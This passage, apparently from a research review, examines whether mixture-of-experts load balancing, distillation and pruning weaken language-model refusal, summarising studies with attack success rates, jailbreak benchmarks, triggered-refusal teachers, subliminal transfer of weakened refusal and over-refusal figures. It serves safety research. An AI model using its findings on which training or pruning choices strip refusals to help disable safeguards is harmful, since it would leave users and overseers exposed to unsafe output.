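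Using experts that the router seldom picks has two drawbacks, although they are the obvious choice because they seem to have capacity to spare. One is that it is hard to get the router to send them anything. When an expert's probability is p, a small rise in its score raises that probability by about p·(1 − p) times as much. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The researchers derive from this a lower limit, proportional to 1/√p, on how far the router's weights must move to produce a given shift in routing. The limit is ten times as high for an expert with a probability of 0.0001 as for one with a probability of 0.01. Moving the weights that far is likely to disturb ordinary requests too.

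The other cost is damage to whatever the rare expert already does. The paper gives an upper limit on the expected harm to general ability from changing one expert:

expected harm ≤ ½·‖Δθ‖²·p·Λ

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change to the expert's weights, p is how often the model uses the expert, and Λ measures how sharply the loss curves as those weights move. Low use reduces the limit because the change affects fewer tokens. Rarely used experts are therefore riskier only if their loss curves sharply enough to outweigh their low use. If p falls by a factor of 100, the limit becomes ten times higher when Λ rises by a factor of 1,000, but ten times lower when Λ rises only tenfold. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that Λ rises by more than p falls. The paper's fine-tuning experiments fit this assumption, since modifying the experts seldom used for general text did the most damage to general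 ability.

MESA turns these considerations into a cost for each expert. In a ranking by use from 0 (most used) to 100 (least used), the expert at position f costs

C = 1/((f + α)·(100 − f)²)

For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, α is 20, so the expert at position 20 has the lowest penalty. The penalty is 1.3 times as large for the most used expert, 1.5 times as large at position 50, and 23 times as large at position 90. Safety functions therefore tend to go to experts that the model uses fairly often, and almost never to the least used.

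The method assigns the duties using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. It minimises that cost plus a penalty for departing from the original routing, again a KL divergence. For a single input, the solution multiplies each expert's original probability by e^(−C/ε), where C is the expert's cost and ε sets how strongly the original routing holds, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose four experts have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, costs of 2, 1, 1 and 5, and ε is 1. The new probabilities are 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.004. Some of the dominant expert's work moves to the two experts with the lowest cost, and the expert with the highest cost gets almost none.

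MESA trains the chosen experts on safety data while training the router towards these targets for harmful requests. For ordinary requests, it sets every cost to zero, so the target is the original routing. The table compares MESA with plain fine-tuning of all the weights on the same 30,000 examples, half about safety and half about general helpfulness. WildJailbreak and Strata are collections of jailbreaks, scored by the percentage of safe replies. GSM8K and MATH-500 are maths tests, scored by the percentage of correct answers.

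| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.40 | 70.50 | 55.95 | 24.80 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.70 | 92.00 | 16.15 | 15.00 |
| MESA | 90.90 | 95.00 | 66.11 | 28.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.30 | 88.00 | 96.66 | 90.60 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.00 | 88.50 | 65.58 | 69.20 |
| MESA | 97.65 | 99.00 | 96.44 | 91.00 |

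The paper's introduction attributes the score of 90.90% to Strata, but its results tables list that figure under WildJailbreak and give 95.00% for Strata.

Plain fine-tuning made both models safer but much worse at mathematics, while MESA made them safer without that loss. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to damaged specialisation among the experts, but the DeepSeek results leave room for doubt. Plain fine-tuning cut DeepSeek's GSM8K score by 71%, while its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell only from 54.11% to 53.71%. MESA raised the GSM8K score ten points above the original model's. Training on safety and general helpfulness seems unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics. The score may partly reflect how fully a model writes out its working, which fine-tuning can change without affecting specialised knowledge.

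In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers trained only the router and left every expert unchanged. DeepSeek's safe replies rose from 43.40% to 60.20% on WildJailbreak and from 70.50% to 86.00% on Strata. Qwen3's rose from 75.30% to 84.40% on WildJailbreak but fell from 88.00% to 78.00% on Strata. Since only the router changed, these differences must come from routing, and Qwen3's drop on Strata shows that training a router for safety can make a model less safe on some prompts. The full method added another 31 percentage points to DeepSeek's score on WildJailbreak, so better routing can't make up for experts that haven't learned to refuse.

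### Experts that every token passes through

Many recent models, including Llama 4 and those in the DeepSeek family, have shared experts, which process every token regardless of which other experts the router chooses. The layer adds their output to that of the chosen experts. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) reasoned that refusal learned by a shared expert would remain active even if the routing changed.

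They applied preference training to the shared experts alone, using about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe replies. The method trains a small set of added weights, at most 0.25% of the model's total, and leaves the router and the other experts unchanged. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After later training on harmful examples |
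|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point in every model. The protection against jailbreaks and later harmful training was modest. An attacker who fine-tuned the model on 300 harmful examples still got harmful answers about half the time or more.

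The paper's most relevant comparison applies the same training to different experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, a variant of the method that also protects neurons already involved in safety cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training a similar number of weights in the three routed experts most active on harmful requests cut it only to 22.2%, and training ten routed experts, with four to five times as many weights, cut it to 18.8%. Routed experts received a noticeably weaker gradient. A shared expert is trained on every token of every safety example, whereas a routed expert is trained only on the tokens that reach it.

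This casts some doubt on the idea that crowding endangers refusal. A shared expert is as crowded as an expert can be, because all ordinary text passes through it, yet it learned to refuse more readily than experts that process a narrower range of text. This evidence concerns only how refusal is learned, and nobody has yet tested whether a shared expert would keep its refusals through long training on harmless text, when ordinary tokens could overwrite them.

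SEAL depends on the shared experts being large enough. Each shared expert in Qwen3.5 has 512 neurons, about a tenth as many as in Qwen1.5-MoE. When Meng and colleagues simulated an attacker who removed safety-related neurons from Qwen3.5's routed experts, harmful requests succeeded 13.2% of the time with SEAL and 5.9% without it. They suspect that strengthening the shared experts disrupted the routed experts, which this model mostly relies on. According to the paper's detailed results, training shared and routed experts together gave an attack success rate of 4.8%. Its summary instead attributes that figure to combining SEAL with router-level defences, which the paper leaves to future work.

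### The dispute over safety experts

All four remedies improved safety, but they imply different things about where refusal is located. SafeMoE and MESA are based on the premise that refusal relies on a few experts. RASA looks for a few experts where refusal fails. However, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that the concentration of refusal in a few experts largely disappears when all the experts chosen for each token are counted, and that part of refusal lies outside the experts.

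Research on expert specialisation in general gives more reason for caution. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what makes the router choose each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For every expert, they found the 20 features (recognisable patterns in the model's internal activity) that best predicted its selection, then grouped them by meaning. The features would fall into one group if the expert handled a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were assigned at random. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so each expert handles many unrelated kinds of text, with only slight thematic unity. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that the router favours across nearly all subjects.

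An expert used heavily for harmful requests may therefore also be used for many other tasks. Damage to it would probably impair ordinary abilities too, so a loss of refusal would be less likely to go unnoticed. If the same experts are used for both refusal and mathematics, that would also explain why wholesale safety training reduces mathematical ability so much.

The findings also differ on which layers matter most. In OLMoE, Kim and colleagues found much more routing drift in the upper layers, and penalising drift in the top half worked about as well as penalising it everywhere. In a model of the same family, RASA's selections fell almost entirely in the first four of 16 layers. The two methods measure different things, so both could be right. But Liang and colleagues report that the average difference between jailbreaks and plain requests was similar in all layers, and that early layers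 dominated the selection because their routing varied more from batch to batch. Selecting the largest of many noisy measurements tends to favour the noisiest ones. The selection was also not especially small. It included between 234 and 265 of the model's 1,024 experts, all in the first six layers, which contain only 384.

Whether dedicated safety experts exist matters less for load balancing than it might seem. Experts differ in how well they handle a given request, so routing could affect refusal even if no expert specialised in it. The restoration test and MESA's router-only training both show directly that routing affects refusal, and neither result requires the experts involved to handle only refusals.

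### From routing to the load-balancing loss

The load-balancing loss can weaken refusal through routing only if it changes how the model routes harmful requests and that change then reduces refusal. SafeMoE, RASA, MESA and SEAL provide evidence on the second step only, because they all begin with finished models and none compares models trained with different balancing coefficients.

Harmful requests make up so little of the traffic that they would barely affect a balancing loss computed over a large batch, so the load can be almost perfectly balanced however they are routed. If they were concentrated on a few experts, that would not show that balancing had failed, or that it had left refusal unharmed.

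The balancing loss also does not protect the experts that a refusal needs, since it ignores how well each expert would handle a token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that balancing by a bias ignores this too. When balancing moves a harmful request to another expert, only the main loss can penalize the change, and only if the training data include such requests.

Lasy and colleagues come closest to connecting balancing with how experts divide their work. They argue that small-batch balancing spreads each subject across experts, so every expert handles parts of several unrelated subjects, which is consistent with the mixture of features they found. But they did not compare models trained with and without the balancing loss, and they offer a second explanation that does not depend on balancing. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several of them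 with little interference. If this is right, refusal might safely share an expert with ordinary text, and crowding would do less harm than one would expect from the token counts.

Balancing could even make refusal easier to protect. According to MESA's analysis, experts that the router rarely uses are hard to recruit, and a balancing loss leaves fewer of them. Sun and colleagues argue that the conflict also runs the other way, because ordinary safety training alters the router enough to unbalance the loads. Safety training would then reduce efficiency, and a developer who restored the balance afterwards might undo some of the safety.

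Researchers could help settle the matter by doing fine-tuning runs that vary only the balancing coefficient and recording both refusal and routing drift on harmful requests. If a model trained with a higher coefficient drifted further and refused less, they could then force it to use the original model's experts. If refusal recovered, that would show that the loss had acted through routing. If refusal stayed low, the damage would lie in the weights or in the representations that reach the experts. For models balanced by a bias, researchers would have to compare the experts chosen, because the bias changes the choice without changing the probabilities Kim and colleagues use to calculate drift.

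## Whether distillation passes on refusal

A distillation loss trains a student model to write what its teacher would, unlike a load-balancing loss, which does not depend on what the model writes. If the teacher refuses a request during training, the student learns to refuse it too. It is less clear how the student responds to requests left out of training, or whether it keeps the refusals it learned earlier.

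### Three ways to imitate a teacher

In the simplest method, the teacher writes an answer y to each prompt x, and the student learns to reproduce it:

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the student's probability for each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, applied to answers generated by the teacher. It needs only the teacher's text, so it works even if the owner keeps the teacher's probabilities private.

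A developer who can see those probabilities can train the student to match them. At each position the loss is a KL divergence, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

L = Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the teacher's probability. Developers often divide both models' scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 into 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19, so unlikely options count for more.

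In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each position. The loss usually swaps the two models' roles:

L = Σ q(v)·log(q(v)/p(v))

The student then gets corrections in situations its own mistakes lead to, such as being halfway through a harmful answer. A safe teacher's text would rarely contain these situations.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

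The forward KL divergence is weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and the reverse by the student's. They treat an unlikely refusal very differently. Suppose that for a borderline request, the teacher starts with "Sure" with probability 0.5, "Here" with 0.4 and "Sorry" with 0.1. The table gives both losses for four possible students.

| "Sure" | "Here" | "Sorry" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
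| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.5555 | 0.4444 | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

As the student's refusal disappears, the forward loss grows without limit. The reverse loss never exceeds 0.105 (−log 0.9) as long as the student keeps the other two openings in the teacher's proportions, so it penalises dropping the refusal only slightly. It penalises refusing too often more heavily than the forward loss does. When refusal is the teacher's likely option, the reverse loss helps safety by discouraging the student from complying.

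Training on the teacher's written answers has the same average effect as the forward loss, but with more noise. If the teacher would open with a refusal once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 sampled answers will probably contain no refusals. The teacher's full probabilities include that small chance every time.

### What the transfer set leaves out

All three losses add up errors on the prompts in the transfer set. A harmful request outside the set contributes nothing to the gradient, so two students could match the teacher on every training prompt, yet one could refuse that request and the other comply. Training can affect the response only indirectly, by changing weights the model uses for both harmful and harmless requests.

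The effect of distilling on harmless examples depends on whether the student has already had safety training. A safety-trained chat model only has to keep its existing refusal behaviour, while a student that starts from pre-trained weights has never learned to refuse and would have to learn it from those examples.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether harmless data can teach a new refusal. They trained teachers to refuse any prompt containing a trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They then trained students on the teachers' responses to harmless prompts, with no examples of the triggered refusal. Some students learned from Dolly, the set of everyday instructions, and others from sequences of numbers. The table shows how often the students refused prompts containing the trigger. The teachers refused at least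 99% of these prompts, and the students refused at most 1.5% before distillation.

| Student | Written answers, numbers | Probabilities, numbers | Written answers, Dolly | Probabilities, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on written answers learned almost nothing of the refusal, while those trained to match the teachers' probabilities on Dolly often learned a good deal of it. But this result is for the most successful of four triggers. The researchers built that trigger from words common in the training text, such as "name" and "many", so the transfer set contained pieces of it. The teachers also refused with one fixed sentence, which is simpler than judging whether a request is dangerous.

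Knowledge of test questions, by contrast, passed to students by all four routes. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this knowledge changes the teacher's outputs in many places, while a triggered refusal changes them only where the trigger is present. Ordinary refusal also occurs only for certain requests, so a student without safety training probably can't learn it from written answers to harmless ones.

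Distillation meant to teach safety can work much better. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes passing safety from SafeLM-1.7B, a model that acquired it in pre-training, to SmolLM2-1.7B. All the distillation methods it compares brought the average attack success rate below 3%. After further fine-tuning, the rate for the on-policy student rose to 5.16%, compared with 14.16% for another method, SafePost. Passing safety to a Llama model was harder because Llama splits text into tokens differently from SafeLM. Pairing the two models' tokens by position left the 3-billion-parameter Llama student with a rate of 23.58% after fine-tuning, while aligning the tokens properly gave a rate of 11.57%.

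### Aligned students and harmless tasks

Budathoki and colleagues trained three small chat models on Dolly. The models could already refuse harmful requests, and training without a teacher usually weakened their refusals about as much as distillation from teachers with 7 to 9 billion weights. The loss was smaller on some tests than others. On AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, attack success rates for the distilled students rose by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

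The damage depended heavily on the special tokens that mark who is speaking. To find out whether the student's or the teacher's format mattered, the researchers distilled Gemma-2-2B with and without these tokens, varying them separately for each model. The table gives the student's attack success rates on SORRY-Bench, compared with 16.0% before distillation.

| | Teacher without markers | Teacher with markers |
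|---|---|---|
| Student without markers | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Student with markers | 18.3% | 51.4% |

The paper's figures suggest that the damage depends on the combination of the student's and teacher's formats, although the paper concludes that the student's format is the main cause. Using markers only on the student's side did no more harm than using none. Plain training with markers did about as much harm as the worst combination, so a teacher reading unmarked text seems to have limited the damage.

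Distillation with markers also changed the model internally. In Gemma, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to the original direction, compared with 0.99 after distillation without markers. The researchers suspect that models learn to associate the markers with refusing, and that many harmless examples in the same format overwrite this association.

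One suggestion is to distil without markers and restore them when the model goes into service. This gives refusal limited protection, because anyone running an open model can leave the markers out, and much of the damage is still there even though it does not show up in the standard test format. When requests arrived without markers, the Gemma student distilled this way complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before training. The corresponding Qwen student complied with 57.7%, slightly more than the one distilled with markers.

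Distillation did more harm than plain training most clearly for Llama on HarmBench, but that result depended on the form of the loss. Switching to reverse KL cut the attack success rate from 39.8% to 26.6%, which removed most of the gap between distillation and plain training. This doesn't contradict the three-token example, which might suggest that reverse KL is worse for refusal, because that example concerned a prompt in the transfer set and this set contained no harmful prompts. Llama's HarmBench results were also erratic. Distillation with markers on half the examples gave 23.1%, lower than with markers on all of them or on none.

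Other features of the study make it hard to attribute the loss of refusals to the efficiency objective. The researchers appear to have fine-tuned the teachers before distillation. In a separate test, fine-tuning with markers raised the SORRY-Bench rate of the 9-billion-weight Gemma from 12.1% to 46.4%, so the students may have imitated teachers that had already lost refusals. The published controls for Gemma trained without markers or a teacher are also inconsistent. One table gives 28.7% and another 17.8%, and the distilled student's 19.2% falls between them. All the training used LoRA on a single set of instructions, and automated judges scored the replies.

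A model can also lose refusals when it is trained on its own outputs. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated self-distillation on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training.

### When the teacher's own refusals are weak

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakness passes to a student through harmless text. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and proceeded as follows:

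1. Find the direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts.
2. Subtract some of that direction while the model runs, which makes it refuse less. This is the weakened teacher.
3. Collect the weakened teacher's written answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.
4. Train one student on each set of answers, and test the students on 100 harmful requests.

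The table shows attack success rates. A strength of zero means an unaltered teacher.

| Strength of the change | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The transfer ratio is the student's rise divided by the teacher's. For Qwen at the greatest strength, the student rose from 6% to 60% and the teacher from 4% to 92%, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61. Llama's highest ratio was 0.32, and its students stayed almost as safe as the control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. At that strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, which may have affected its student.

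The zero-strength row controls for the possibility that any fine-tuning on the same prompts would do equal harm. Fine-tuning on the unaltered teacher's answers raised the rate by one or two percentage points, so the rest of the harm came from what the weakened teacher wrote. This is a weak control, though, because training a model on its own answers changes it little. The study also didn't include a teacher altered in a random direction, so it can't rule out that any alteration of the same size would have similar effects.

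Similar transfer can happen in agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models picked up an unsafe trait from a teacher through filtered data. In one setting, the trait appeared 20 percentage points more often than in a control with the same format, although results varied widely between training runs. A teacher that misbehaved only after a trigger did not pass that behaviour on, but it had not learned the behaviour well itself.

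König's student models inherited weakened refusal from written answers alone, whereas Mansurov's learned almost nothing about a triggered refusal from the same kind of material. This is probably because subtracting a direction changes how the teacher processes every prompt, even harmless ones, so any answer can carry a trace of the change, while a refusal that depends on a trigger leaves no trace in most answers. If this is right, harmless data can spread a general loss of refusal more easily than it can teach a specific refusal.

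### Answers from a safer teacher

Adding harmful prompts to the transfer set doesn't guarantee that refusal will improve. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained students on answers that OpenAI's o1-mini wrote to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. It tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, where the teacher gave unsafe replies only 3.1% of the time. The table shows the students' rates of unsafe replies.

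| Student | Before distillation | After training on all the answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed that distillation made Gemma and Qwen less safe, but did not confirm this for Llama, whose small rise could be due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result (19.8%). Three larger students with 12 to 14 billion weights also became less safe.

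The researchers propose three causes. About a third of the teacher's answers were "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing outright, and a student might copy the willingness to discuss without the judgement behind it. Students might also magnify the teacher's few mistakes. The third cause, which the researchers consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting.

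The researchers' experiment supports the first cause better than the last, general forgetting. Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been originally when trained only on simple refusals, even though general forgetting persisted and their scores on primary-school maths stayed down (Llama's fell from 70.4% to 61.5%). However, dropping the boundary answers also made the training set smaller, and the researchers did not try removing the same number of answers at random. They also did not test the idea that students magnify the teacher's mistakes.

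The study also lacks a comparison with answers from another source. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) includes such a comparison. On matched data, a model that learned from its own replies balanced safety and reasoning better than one that imitated an external teacher, which gives some support to the view that the source matters.

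### Distilled reasoning models

The most widely studied distilled models come from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples to make them reason the same way. The fine-tuning had uneven effects on safety, which was not its aim.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared six of these models with those they took to be the originals. The table shows how the models responded to risky questions in Chinese.

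| Distilled model | Refusals, original → distilled | Harmful replies, original → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

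Zhang and colleagues describe an overall decline in safety. Four of the six models did worse on their multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, and all six refused fewer questions about discrimination. But harmful replies became less common in four models. The other two are Qwen models that, according to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, DeepSeek built from versions without instruction training. Zhang's team compared them with the instruction-trained versions, so those two students may never have learned the refusals they seem to have lost.

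*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports on an attack that adds text imitating a model's reasoning to the end of a harmful prompt. On AdvBench, the attack's success rate against the 70-billion-weight Llama was 7.9% before distillation and 58.6% after it. The size of the change is uncertain because the two papers name different versions of Llama as the original. Distillation made some Qwen models more resistant to the same attack.

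Training a student model on DeepSeek-R1's safe answers doesn't reliably make the student safe. According to *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a safe final answer can follow risky reasoning, such as reasoning that acknowledges a danger and then elaborates on it anyway. A student trained on both the reasoning and the answer learns the risky reasoning too. Filtering out every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data.

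Imitation may also produce shallow deliberation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether the distilled 8-billion-weight Llama refused depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, but the two models differ in many other ways. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that student models that learned to reason about safety from a teacher remained less safe than their teachers, partly because of behaviour they kept from before this training.

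Further safety training can restore refusals, but it can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen refused 72% of harmful requests that appeared openly in a long text and 1.6% of harmless prompts. Two safety-tuned versions refused all of those harmful requests, but they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts.

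### Correcting the student's own replies

One way to limit this drawback is to let the model write in its own style and correct only what affects safety. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already used a model's own responses as training text to reduce forgetting. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training on another model's answers raised the safety of the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen by 25.3% but clearly weakened its reasoning, which training on its own answers largely preserved. Erichson and Dong used on-policy distillation with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, and gave the teacher extra safety instructions that the student did not see.

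Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, narrowed the correction further, to 50 tokens of the vocabulary:

1. Add a refusal direction to the model's internal activity to create a teacher that refuses almost everything.
2. Have this teacher refuse harmless prompts. At each position, find the 200 tokens whose probability has risen most in relative terms, and give each a vote.
3. Keep the 50 tokens with the most votes, such as "illegal" and "harmful".
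4. Have the student write eight replies to each of 100 harmful prompts, and train it with the reverse KL loss, summed only over those 50 tokens.

The shortened loss also moves the student only part of the way towards a teacher that refuses everything, because each term, q·log(q/p), is lowest when the student's probability q is about 37% of the teacher's probability p.

The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over seven sets of harmful prompts, and general ability, averaged over five tests.

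| Model | Attack success rate | General ability | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

The Qwen models became clearly safer, while the Llama models improved only a little. Both families still refused few harmless prompts, even though the teacher refused at least 96% of the same prompts. However, over-refusal nearly doubled in the Qwen models, and the 805 prompts were everyday requests, not the harmless but dangerous-sounding ones that usually provoke over-refusal.

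General ability was preserved less well when the models sampled their replies at random instead of always choosing the most probable token. With random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on a hard maths test fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

Restricting the loss to safety tokens and using reverse KL both helped preserve ability. With forward KL, Qwen2.5-7B's average on a maths test and a coding test was 49.5, compared with 53.8 for the full method. Li and colleagues did not report safety scores for that comparison, so it doesn't show which loss is better for teaching refusal. Safety is also sensitive to the choice of tokens. When the unaltered Llama-3-8B wrote the text for step 2 in place of the refusing teacher, the vote selected line breaks and other formatting. Training on those tokens raised one attack success rate from 1% to 75%.

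*EOPSA* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, updating only about 2% of the tokens in the student's replies. SafeSteer depends on a refusal direction in the original model, so it can't teach refusal to a student that never learned it. Li and colleagues applied SafeSteer only to chat models that still refused nearly all harmful requests, not to students whose refusal had already been weakened by distillation.

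## Whether pruning removes refusal before other abilities

A distilled student loses refusals when the text it learns from lacks them. Pruning sets weights to zero, which may directly remove any refusals that relied on them. Engineers can prune a model during or after training, and refusal is at risk for different reasons in each case.

### Pruning during training

One method is a sparsity penalty, an auxiliary loss on the sizes of the weights:

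L = L_main + a·Σ|wᵢ|

The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, equal to its coefficient a, however small the weight is. A weight stays away from zero only if the main loss pulls back hard enough. Suppose the model uses a certain weight only for refusal, and each refusal token pulls on it with a force of at most 2. If 1 token in 10,000 involves refusal, the average pull is at most 0.0002. The weight can stay above zero with a coefficient of 0.0001, but a coefficient of 0.001 drives it to zero. If the training data contain no refusals, any positive coefficient will eventually drive it to zero.

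A sparsity penalty is a better fit than load balancing for the argument that efficiency objectives erode safety. The load-balancing gradient may be unrelated to the direction that matters for refusal, whereas a sparsity penalty always opposes whatever keeps a weight away from zero.

A second method attaches a mask, a number m between 0 and 1, to each weight or neuron, and multiplies by it. Training adjusts the masks while charging for each one that stays open:

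L = L_main(m) + a·Σmᵢ

Afterwards the engineer deletes everything with a mask near zero. Roughly, a neuron survives if deleting it would raise the average main loss by more than the coefficient a. If deleting a neuron raises the loss on refusal tokens by 5 and changes nothing else, the average loss rises by 0.0005 when 0.01% of tokens bear on refusal, and by 0.08 when 1.6% do. With a set to 0.001, the neuron survives only in the second case.

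In gradual pruning, developers delete a few weights, train the model for a while, and repeat until it reaches its target size. The remaining weights can take over the functions of the deleted ones, as long as the training data still include examples that require those functions.

The best-known experiments on pruning and refusal delete weights from a finished chat model without further training, rather than using any of these methods. They can show how deleting those weights affects refusal, but not whether a training objective would have removed the same ones.

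### Scores and calibration data

To prune a finished model, an engineer gives each weight a score and deletes the lowest. The magnitude score is just the weight's size, |Wᵢⱼ|, where Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. The Wanda score, named after "weights and activations", also considers how active the input is:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values that input j takes over all the calibration tokens. Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and deletes the lowest-scoring share of each group.

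In the following example, four weights feed one output and the calibration data contain 10,000 tokens. Only harmful requests strongly activate the input to the last weight.

| Weight | Input on ordinary tokens | Input on harmful tokens | Wanda score, ordinary text only | Wanda score, 1% harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
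| 0.50 (refusal) | 0.01 | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |

If Wanda deletes half of these weights after calibration on ordinary text, it deletes the refusal weight first, even though that weight is the largest and the magnitude score would have kept it. If 1% of the calibration tokens are harmful, the refusal weight ranks second and survives. It needs a score above 10, the second-lowest of the other scores, and about 45 harmful tokens in 10,000 are enough to reach that. With only 12 harmful tokens in 10,000, its score would be 5.2 and Wanda would still delete it.

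The example assumes that ordinary text hardly activates the refusal weight's input. If the model uses that input to evaluate every request, ordinary calibration data will be enough to protect the weight from pruning.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the pruning method Wanda to delete half the weights of two Llama chat models. They calibrated Wanda either on Alpaca, with safety-related prompts filtered out, or on harmful requests that Llama-2 had refused. The table gives attack success rates on 100 other harmful requests, sent alone or with an adversarial suffix (text optimised to defeat refusal).

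| Model | Plain requests | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, unpruned | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, calibrated on Alpaca | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda, calibrated on harmful requests | 17% | 13% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unpruned | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on Alpaca | 4% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on harmful requests | 1% | 4% |

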